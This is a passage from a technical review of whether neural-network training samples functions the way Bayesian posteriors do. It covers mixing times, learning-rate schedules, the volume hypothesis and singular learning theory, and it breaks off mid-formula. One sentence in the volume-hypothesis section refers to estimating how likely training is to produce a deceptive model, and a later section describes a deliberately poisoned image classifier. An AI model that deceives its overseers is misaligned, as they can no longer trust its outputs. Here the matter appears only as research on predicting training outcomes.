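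Under these conditions, SGLD comes close to the Gibbs distribution in a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/T, the number of weights d and the inverse of the spectral gap. However, the conditions guarantee only that the inverse gap is at most exponential in d + 1/T, so the guaranteed number of steps is exponential in the number of weights. Raginsky and colleagues call their estimate of the gap very conservative, and the structure of a particular problem might remove the dependence on d. The exponential dependence on 1/T is unavoidable when the loss has several separate minima. *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) slightly corrects one step of the argument, but the inverse gap still dominates its bound without further geometric assumptions.

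Some simple networks don't meet the first condition. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) proves that the squared loss of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, is a polynomial of degree 2N. With two or more layers, the gradient grows faster than the weights, so a sampler that moves in discrete steps can diverge. For the loss w⁴/4, a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηw². At η = 0.01, any weight beyond about 14 overshoots and lands further out on the other side, and the next step takes it further still. Gaussian noise will eventually push a weight that far, though this may take extremely long. The paper also finds that samplers can measure the geometry around one solution in networks with up to about 100 million weights, so a sampler that can't cover the whole space may still be useful locally.

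Large networks also tend to need low temperatures. Each direction of a bowl adds T/2 to the average loss, so keeping the total below 0.1 with a million weights requires a temperature below 2 × 10⁻⁷. At that temperature, a barrier of 0.1 multiplies the crossing time by at least e⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Flat directions add less, so real networks can run at higher temperatures than this, but lowering the temperature to reduce the loss still slows crossing.

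### How a decaying learning rate helps

Lowering the noise during training avoids this conflict for some losses. Ozgul and colleagues study losses that, after a rotation of the weights, become a sum of separate terms that each depend on only a few coordinates. They prove that SGD with a slowly decaying learning rate finds a nearly optimal point with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d. With a small fixed learning rate, SGD can require exponentially many steps.

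One of their test functions shows why. Each weight x contributes (x² − 1)² + 0.3x to the loss, which gives it a good well near −1 and a bad one near 1. The bad well is about 0.6 higher, and a weight must climb about 0.72 to leave it. With 400 weights at temperature 0.08, an average of only about 0.25 weights would be in the bad well at equilibrium, and crossing takes about 8,000 times as long as moving within a well. Training can then lower the temperature without much risk of leaving weights in the bad well. At a fixed temperature of 0.005, which would keep the noise from adding more than about 1 to the total loss, crossing would take about 10⁶² times as long as moving within a well.

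The proof works because each phase gives the next a good starting distribution. The spectral gap measures convergence from the worst start, so Ozgul and colleagues use a weaker inequality, which gives a much faster rate when the start is already close to equilibrium. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian and that SGD approaches equilibrium about as fast as Langevin dynamics within each group of coordinates. In simulations, decay also worked well on a function the theorem does not cover, in which neighbouring weights interact. The weights of a neural network interact far more. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no schedule can be fast on every non-convex loss.

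### Low loss without mixing

Two further results guarantee low training loss without requiring the weights to mix. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study Langevin dynamics with a penalty on large weights that matches the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights. The stationary distribution is the initial one multiplied by exp(−L/T) and rescaled. An inequality based on the second law of thermodynamics limits how far the distribution of the weights can be from the initial one at any time. Properties that are almost certain at initialisation therefore remain likely throughout training. One of these properties keeps the gradient large whenever the loss is large.

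The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor, at a rate independent of the temperature. The theorem covers squared loss, smooth activations that are bounded in the last hidden layer, and sufficiently distinct inputs. It also requires very wide layers. For n training examples and standard weight scaling, the required width grows roughly as n² with one hidden layer and n³ with several. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion units. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for sufficiently wide networks, with noise inversely proportional to the number of weights. That guarantee relies on a local condition under which the slope can be zero only where the loss is lowest.

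These theorems help explain why training works, but they also make it harder to infer from low loss that training has reached equilibrium. If every run can reach low loss without mixing, low loss is no evidence that runs reach the different low-loss functions in Gibbs proportions.

### Weights can keep moving after functions settle

The stationary distribution can predict which function a network learns even if the weights don't visit every basin. No run could go through every ordering of a layer's hidden units, but reordering them doesn't change the function. Movement between basins that compute different functions does matter, because exploring one basin thoroughly doesn't bring the relative probabilities of the basins to their stationary values.

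Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, found that the weights of an image classifier did not settle even locally. They trained PreResNet32, a convolutional network, for thousands of epochs (passes through the data) and measured the distance between snapshots of its weights. If the weights had reached a stationary distribution around one minimum, this distance should have levelled off as the time between snapshots grew. Instead it kept increasing until it was about as large as the weights' distance from the origin. Averaging two snapshots from the same run improved test accuracy by 2 percentage points, which suggests that the run stayed in one broad region. Li and colleagues note that averaging networks from different initialisations brings no such improvement. The initialisation therefore still affected which region the weights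 occupied, although a curved path of low loss might connect regions that a straight line does not.

The same work contains the best evidence that functions settle quickly. It concerns networks with normalisation layers. Because rescaling all the weights leaves their outputs unchanged, the function changes at a speed set by the effective learning rate η/r², where r is the length of the list of weights. Li and colleagues define γ = (r²/η)² and derive

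dγ/dt = −4ηλγ + 2σ²

where t counts steps, λ is the weight decay and σ² is the total gradient noise when the weights have length 1. If σ² stays roughly constant, the influence of the initial γ fades as exp(−4ηλt). At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, less than 2 per cent of it remains after 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs on 50,000 images with batches of 128.

This calculation covers only the length of the weights. Li and colleagues' *fast equilibrium conjecture* also covers the network's outputs. They conjecture that after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), the distribution of outputs on any given input no longer depends on the starting distribution, except for pathological starts such as a network whose neurons are all inactive.

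Li and colleagues tested the conjecture by training a small network on handwritten digits under three schedules, 500 times each. The schedules began with different learning rates or weight decays, but from epoch 81 the product of the two, ηλ, was the same in all three. From then on, their average training and test errors were almost the same. For each test image, Li and colleagues also compared how often the networks trained under each schedule gave each answer. The measured differences between schedules shrank as they included more runs, as they would if the true distributions were equal. In another test, they disturbed a larger classifier's effective learning rate after it had settled, and the recovery time was nearly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

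These results make it plausible that the distribution over functions settles in far less time than the exponential mixing time for weights. They don't show that the resulting distribution is a Gibbs distribution or a Bayesian posterior. The comparisons used ordinary test images, on which most networks give the right answer. A behaviour that appears in one run out of 10,000 would probably be absent from all 500 runs of a schedule. Because all the schedules used the same task, the experiments don't show that training erases the effects of earlier training on other data.

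### Features that arrive one after another

The function a deep linear network learns can depend a lot on when training stops. If the weights start small, training moves past a series of saddle points, where the loss plateaus before falling again. Each time the loss falls, the network learns one more component of the target function, starting with the strongest.

For a network with two layers and no noise, the learned strength a of a component with true strength s follows

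da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Suppose one component has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has learned half of the first by time 1.04 and half of the second by time 3.45. If training stops at time 2, the network has learned the first almost completely and only about 5 per cent of the second. A smaller initial value would delay both. The stationary distribution contains no information about these learning times.

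Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, add batch noise to this model. They assume that the layers stay balanced, that the components do not interfere with one another, and that each batch contains new examples with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The network still learns the components in order of strength, and the noise mainly changes how long each takes. In experiments, the general pattern held even when the networks were not fully balanced and the components interfered somewhat.

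The end state depends on whether the labels are noisy. If they are exact, every example's gradient vanishes once the network matches the target, so batch noise vanishes too and each component settles at its true strength. Langevin noise would keep each component moving. With noisy labels, batch noise persists, and each component's stationary distribution is approximately Gaussian, with variance proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, times the variance of the label noise. However, Corlouer and colleagues suspect that even with noisy labels SGD eventually collapses to a single value. The temperature we assign to SGD therefore depends on the data as well as the training settings, and for exactly learnable data it can fall to zero at a fixed learning rate.

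### Schedules and successive stages

When the learning rate falls, runs can stay split between basins in the proportions set at an earlier, higher temperature. In the two-basin example from the first section, the wide basin was favoured by about 7 to 1 at temperature 0.01, and the narrow one by about 21 to 1 at 0.005. If the lowest pass between them is 0.1 above the wide basin's minimum, leaving the wide basin takes about 22,000 times as long as moving around inside it at 0.01, and about 485 million times as long at 0.005. A run could therefore cross often at 0.01 and never at 0.005. If the temperature dropped suddenly from 0.01 to 0.005, the odds would stay near 7 to 1 for the wide basin, and the Gibbs distribution at the final temperature would wrongly predict that most runs end in the narrow one.

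Something similar happens in normalised networks. Li and colleagues point out that cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten at first cuts the effective learning rate by the same factor, but the effective rate then slowly rises until it is only about √10 times lower than before the cut. Practitioners usually stop soon after the last cut, when accuracy is best, so the network doesn't reach the new equilibrium. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, runs that reach equilibrium and then all follow the same schedule still have matching distributions over functions. Their early history would then not matter, even though the final distribution is not stationary.

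Large language models often see most of their training data only once, and in this setting noise may have little influence on the solution. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on convolutional networks and transformers, in which switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. If noise does have little influence, the path of steepest descent from the initial weights predicts the result better than a stationary distribution does.

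Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If p₁ is the distribution of weights after the first stage, the distribution after the second is

p₂(w) = ∫ K(w | v) p₁(v) dv

where K(w | v) is the probability density of ending the second stage at w after starting it at v. If the second stage mixes completely, K does not depend on v and the first stage has no influence on the result. Otherwise, p₂ depends on both stages.

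Fine-tuning usually has too few steps, and steps that are too small, for the weights to reach the stationary distribution. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW's weight decay removes one millionth of each weight per step. After 5,000 steps, 99.5 per cent of the starting value remains in any direction that the fine-tuning gradient does not affect. Oberman suggests modelling this stage as motion within a single basin, where the weights can reach equilibrium quickly, although they may pass through unsafe regions first. Even if the weights fully reached equilibrium within that basin, earlier training would still have determined which basin they were in.

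Reinforcement learning depends on its starting point in another way, because the model generates the outputs it learns from. If the starting model produces a certain output with probability one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly not include it. Training then cannot use that output's reward, and the output's probability changes only as a side effect of learning from other outputs.

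## Do trained networks appear as often as Bayesian sampling says?

For small classifiers trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples, the functions that training reaches most often are also the most probable under Bayesian sampling. The match is weaker for rare functions, for noisy labels and for very small training sets.

The idea that training and Bayesian sampling should find each function equally often began with experiments on random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues set the weights of their seven-input network at random and recorded each resulting function as a string of 128 output bits. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) can shorten its string. The functions that appeared most often all had low complexity. The curve they fitted gives the most common function a probability of 1/ln(2¹²⁸), or about 1 in 89. If all 2¹²⁸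 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

A result from information theory predicts this pattern. If a rule for turning inputs into outputs is itself simple, then the probability of getting the output x from a random input obeys

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule. In this case the input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function they compute. The bound only limits how common complex functions can be. It would still hold if every function were equally likely, so the bias towards simple functions is an experimental finding. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same bias, with another measure of complexity, when a four-layer convolutional network with random weights labelled 1,000 small photographs.

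They argue that training inherits this bias because simple functions occupy most of the volume of weight space, and that simple functions generalise well because real data have structure. In line with this, the seven-input network generalised poorly when they trained it on complex target functions.

### Counting the functions that training reaches

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested directly whether training inherits the bias. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on every example in a small, fixed test set, usually of 100 examples. This definition was broad enough for the same function to turn up more than once.

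In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers to the 100 test images, and every one of them is compatible with a perfect score on the training set. Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times from fresh random weights and counted how often each set of answers appeared. They then compared these frequencies with the posterior probability

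P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for functions f that fit the training set S. P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. P(S) is the same for every f, so only volume can make one function more probable than another, and the comparison is a direct test of the volume hypothesis.

The same few dozen functions accounted for 90 per cent of both the training runs and the posterior samples. The probability of each common function under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability, which is close agreement given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

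Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other binary tasks, with 10,000 to a million runs per experiment. The tasks were sorting pictures of clothing with fully connected and convolutional networks, judging film reviews with a recurrent network, and classifying radar signals from the ionosphere. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate function more probable both in training and under the posterior.

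The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta all correlated well with the posterior, but Adam's frequencies were closest to Adagrad's, and RMSprop's to Adadelta's. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent, close to the 2.20 per cent for batches of 128. With squared loss, larger batches reduced the error instead. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot predict these changes.

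### Limits of the agreement

In most experiments, training stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly. The weights had not settled by then, so the agreement can't be evidence that SGD had reached a stationary distribution. It supports the weaker claim that training tends to find functions with a large volume first. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, which, long before any equilibrium, tends to find the structures that many different genotypes produce. Stopping early doesn't seem to create the agreement, because the match was about as good in one test with Adagrad that continued for 64 epochs after the first perfect score.

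The agreement also rests on fewer independent facts than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks' errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole set of answers is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If SGD and the posterior misclassify each of the few difficult images about equally often, they will also agree on about how likely hundreds of combinations of those errors are.

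SGD and Bayesian sampling agree less well on how often rare functions appear. In the main experiment, 913 functions appeared in both samples. They accounted for 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples but only 97.70 per cent of the training runs. SGD produced a function outside this shared set in 2.3 per cent of runs, about 58 times the rate in the posterior samples (0.04 per cent). For predicting rare failures, this discrepancy may matter more than the agreement on common functions.

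Noisy labels make the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling much larger. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.8 per cent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues think a function's volume in parameter space predicts training well only when volumes differ enormously between functions. Noisy labels reduce these differences, so other influences on the optimiser have more effect.

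This method of counting doesn't extend to large models. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required, so if 100 images take about 10⁶ runs, 200 would take about 10¹². If a function never appears in a million runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3 in a million.

### Exact posteriors and cold ones

Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior of the networks they trained with that of infinitely wide networks, rather than sampling it directly. In an infinitely wide network, each output is a sum of very many small random contributions, so the network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For squared loss, conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only linear algebra and gives the infinitely wide network's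 posterior exactly. Cross-entropy needs a further approximation, and the match with the trained networks was less close in that case. The infinite-width approximation also leaves out how finite networks adapt their hidden features to the data.

Sampling the posterior of a finite network is much harder, and an early attempt seemed to show that trained networks do not resemble posterior samples. In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) used a method related to SGLD to sample the posteriors of an image classifier and a text classifier. The samples' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. They improved when the temperature was well below 1, which researchers call the cold posterior effect.

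If trained networks were samples from the posterior at temperature 1, averaging posterior samples should do at least as well as a typical trained network, because the cross-entropy of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the separate predictions. Since the average did worse, either the sampler was inaccurate, the assumed prior and likelihood were wrong for the data, or SGD favours better functions than the posterior does.

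*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) addressed the sampler's accuracy by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives the weights a random momentum, moves them across the loss surface as if without friction, and then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for numerical error. It computes each gradient on the whole training set, which avoids batch noise but takes an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 specialised processors. They found that averaged predictions at temperature 1 were better than those of standard training, and that the cold posterior effect came largely from data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. The copies provide extra evidence that the usual likelihood leaves out, and lowering the temperature may compensate for this.

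Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, offers another explanation. People who build image data sets often discard images when labellers disagree. If three people must independently choose the same label, and each does so with probability p, the image is kept with that label with probability p³. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, which has much the same effect as a lower temperature.

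These explanations make the cold posterior effect much weaker evidence against the Bayesian account, but they don't show that trained networks are posterior samples. Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged predictions of separately trained networks still differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also found that the Bayesian average was more accurate than SGD on ordinary test images but less accurate on corrupted ones, so a close match on one test set doesn't guarantee a close match on another.

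### Guessing the weights

Another way to test the volume hypothesis is to train networks without gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this with several methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). The simplest, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This samples exactly from the posterior that Mingard and colleagues had to approximate. With few training examples, Chiang and colleagues found that such methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

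Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. A random labelling matches 16 yes-or-no labels once in about 65,000 attempts, and 40 labels once in about a trillion. A network's bias can change these odds, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match between SGD and guess-and-check to how Chiang and colleagues initialised SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6 per cent and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check's accuracy barely changed.

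A network with large initial weights produces large outputs, so its cross-entropy is close to zero as soon as it classifies every example correctly. The gradients then vanish and SGD almost stops. Guess-and-check is unaffected because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class has the larger output.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the training examples, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the usual way. In this setting, most of the volume of weights that fit the training data corresponds to functions with mediocre test accuracy, and SGD moves away from those functions.

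Part of the difference may come from the loss rather than the optimiser. Guess-and-check accepts any network with no training errors, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin between classes widens, so a posterior based on cross-entropy would also favour wide margins. The loss can't explain the whole difference, though, because after a single epoch, networks trained with SGD had margins similar to those of guessed networks, and at equal margins their average test accuracy was still higher.

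Peleg and Hein varied the size of the networks to separate the optimiser's influence from the architecture's. Increasing width improved performance with SGD but hardly changed it with guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check, and the same or worse with SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

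Chiang and colleagues concluded that width helps guess-and-check too, because among networks with the same normalised loss, the wider ones did better. They normalised by dividing the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein object that this product relates differently to the margin at different widths. When they divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein's main results use plain test accuracy, so they do not depend on either normalisation.

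Peleg and Hein's results need not contradict those of Mingard and colleagues, who used 10,000 training images instead of 16. Mingard and colleagues found that the correlation with the posterior became much tighter as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. The optimiser's bias may matter most when many functions that fit the data have similar volumes. Guess-and-check can't test this at larger scale because it would take too much compute.

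### When do most fitting weights generalise?

Theory can describe training sets that are too large for guess-and-check, which draws a network's weights at random until the network fits the data. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produced the labels, and they apply guess-and-check to a wider network, the student. If random student weights compute the teacher's function with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p attempts, because any student that computes the teacher's function fits the data.

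A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than exp(−εN). Among 1/p guesses, the expected number of such functions that fit by luck is therefore below exp(−εN)/p. This is small once N is well above log(1/p)/ε. The full theorem guarantees an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

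The remaining question is how small p is. A wide student can copy a narrow teacher by setting the outgoing weights of its extra units to zero. The incoming weights of those units can then take any values, so a huge number of weight settings compute the teacher's function. Complex functions need more units, which leaves fewer weights free. This is one reason simple functions take up more volume in weight space.

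For example, suppose a student has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, its teacher has 10 hidden units, and each weight can take one of four values. The student has about 102,000 weights, but only 2,011 of them need particular values for it to match the teacher, so log(1/p) is at most 2,011 × log 4, or about 2,800. Guess-and-check would need about 28,000 examples to reach an error of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A bound based on the total number of weights would give about 1.4 million.

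The theorem requires a small enough teacher to exist, which is hard to verify for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the theorem would explain ResNet50's 25 per cent error on ImageNet photographs if the teacher had only 5 per cent of the student's channels in each layer and about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, because training a network that narrow might fail to find it.

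The main result of Buzaglo and colleagues requires weights with a limited set of values, and they cover continuous weights only for two-layer networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the theory to continuous weights at any depth. An exact copy of the teacher then has no volume, so the paper shows that the teacher's behaviour survives small changes to every weight. For a student of width W and depth D, a teacher of width w and depth d, and n examples, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. The theory also allows some labels to be wrong, even though the student must fit them. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound allows an error of order Wε. For a student of width 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

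Both bounds become weaker as the student gets wider, and guess-and-check itself can fail at large widths. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in one setting it does no better than chance as width grows. Their networks reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices together. The true matrix has low rank, so a few patterns determine all its entries. When the weight matrices are very wide and random, the entries of their product become independent Gaussians, so fitting the measured parts provides no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the true matrix, at least for two layers without a nonlinearity and with suitable measurements.

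Greater depth has the opposite effect. A normalised product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, most random products that fit the measurements are close to the true matrix. The probability that guess-and-check fails falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed both trends.

The result on width applies to activation functions symmetric about zero, such as tanh, and to networks tested only on measurements unrelated to the training ones. Mingard and colleagues' classifiers used ReLU units, and their test images resembled the training images, so a very wide network could still generalise there. The volume hypothesis therefore depends on the architecture and the task, even before considering the optimiser.

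### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate several claims called the "volume hypothesis". The strongest is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior over weights, which they think is probably false for real networks. In principle SGLD would sample from this posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time, and SGD also has the wrong distribution within each basin.

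Gradient descent without noise shows how large this second error can be. In a bowl with curvature h, the spread of the weights shrinks as exp(−ht). If the weights start equally spread in every direction, then after time 2 their spread is e⁶, or about 400, times as wide in a direction of curvature 1 as in a direction of curvature 4. Under the Gibbs distribution, it would be twice as wide. Uneven batch noise does not correct this difference.

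Their weaker claim, which applies only between basins, is that the probability of ending in a basin is proportional to its probability under the prior, here the distribution of initial weights. For training without noise, this is true by definition, because a run ends in whichever basin it starts in. The claim becomes informative only if we add that large basins also contain a large volume of low-loss weights.

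Scherlis and Belrose also propose a version that allows for errors. For two sets of low-loss weights, A and B, the odds that training ends in one or the other satisfy

log(odds) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(density in A / density in B)

The volume of a set of weights is its probability under the prior, and its density is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of those weights. Every density is 1 at the start of training, so volume alone determines the odds. The hypothesis is that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training.

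The hypothesis could be true and still allow large errors. Suppose A has a million times the volume of B, but training favours the weights in B by a factor of 1,000. Volume has the larger effect, as the hypothesis requires, so A is still 1,000 times as likely as B. But anyone who used volume alone would underestimate the odds of B by a factor of 1,000, which is a serious problem for arguments that use volume to estimate how likely a deceptive model is.

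### Measuring the volume around a trained network

To estimate the volume term, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and choose a random direction in weight space. They move in that direction until the network's output probabilities differ from the originals by a set amount, usually an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.01 nats. The distance they travel is the radius r in that direction. For a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

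The large exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10⁴³²¹, times as much. A few extremely long directions contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using the gradient statistics that Adam already stores, and correct the average for the uneven sampling. They also measure volume under the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights, because some weights have no effect on the output and would make the ordinary volume infinite.

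The estimates are still likely to be too low, but they are very unlikely to be much too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m. So if two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly better. Nobody knows how far even the best estimates fall below the true volume.

Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to give wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. At the end of training it also had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, even when they measured volume only on images without poisoned labels. For much of training, though, it had the larger volume. This reversed at around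 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poisoned images diverged strongly. Early in training, a large volume may just mean that a network has learned little.

The largest model Scherlis and Belrose measured was Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that random initial weights would match its behaviour with probability about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume of matching weights around the model shrank steadily during training, as they expected for a network that was learning more. This result covers one training run and does not compare other functions that training might have reached. They suggest that a direct test could measure the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, because the probability of drawing initial weights from that set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour.

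## What does singular learning theory predict about which solution wins?

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian posterior favours a simple but less accurate solution when data are scarce, and a more complex and accurate one when data are plentiful. A solution is complex here if the volume of good weights around it shrinks quickly as the allowed loss shrinks. Several small networks have moved between solutions in this order during training. The theory does not predict how long a network will take to make such a move, or explain why some functions have more volume than others.

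### Measuring volume when the bottom is flat

The bell-curve method that gave the odds between two basins in the first section fails where the curvature is zero. Zero curvature is common in neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Classical theory, however, assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different model, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Statisticians call a model regular if it satisfies this assumption and its expected loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that are not regular.

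The two-weight loss u²w² shows the problem. It is zero whenever u or w is zero, so the best weights form two lines that cross at the origin. The curvature along each line is zero. At the crossing, every second derivative is zero, so a quadratic approximation is completely flat there, although the loss rises in every direction except along the two lines.

Watanabe's theory counts volume directly instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of that solution's loss. For small ε,

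V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, and c is a constant. In a bowl with d directions, the weights can move about √ε in each, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes 2λ as an effective number of dimensions. A completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds 1/4, because w can be as large as ε^(1/4).

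Suppose a network has ten weights. If the loss curves upwards in all ten directions, λ is 5, and reducing the allowed excess loss by a factor of 100 divides the volume by 100⁵, or ten billion. If the loss curves upwards in only four directions and is flat in the other six, λ is 2, and the same reduction divides the volume by only 100², or 10,000.

### How much data a complex solution needs

The posterior weight of a region U is the integral of exp(−nL(w)) times the prior over U, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum contribute little. The volume of the remaining weights is roughly n^(−λ), so the region's total weight is roughly exp(−nL)·n^(−λ), with L now standing for the minimum loss. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula, without its smaller terms:

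F = nL + λ log n

F is the free energy from the first section divided by the temperature, which here is 1/n. The region with the lowest F has the most posterior probability. The two basins in the first section had the same λ, so the ratio of their volumes was 1,024 at every temperature. When λ differs between solutions, the ratio of their volumes depends on n.

Consider an accurate solution with a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 50, and a simple one with a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 20:

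| Training examples | F, accurate solution | F, simple solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | about 10¹¹¹ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,430 | about 10⁶³ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 200,000 | 2,610 | 2,644 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for the accurate solution |

The two solutions are equally likely when 0.002n = 30 log n, which happens at about 180,000 examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that n/log n at the switch equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in loss. Near the switch, adding about 5,000 examples shifts the odds from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the accurate one. Researchers call this abrupt change a Bayesian phase transition.

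The terms the formula leaves out can greatly change when the switch happens. If the low-loss region around the accurate solution extended 10 per cent further along each of 1,000 flat directions, its posterior weight would be about e⁹⁵ times larger, and the switch would come at about 129,000 examples. Elliott and colleagues also point out that the formula needs an extra condition at a minimum that is not the lowest, such as the simple solution here, and this condition has to be checked case by case.

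The formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples, n, grows. A network usually trains on a fixed data set, so n stays the same during training. To learn anything about training from the formula, we need some reason to think that the optimiser also tends towards solutions with low coefficients.

### Drifting along a valley of zero loss

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, looks for such a reason in Langevin dynamics. The weights start at zero training loss and follow

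dx = −β∇V dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss on a fixed data set and β is a large number that corresponds to one over the learning rate. As β grows, the weights become confined to the set where V is zero. Larsson studies how they move within it.

The simplest example has two weights and the loss

V = x₁^(2a) x₂^(2b)

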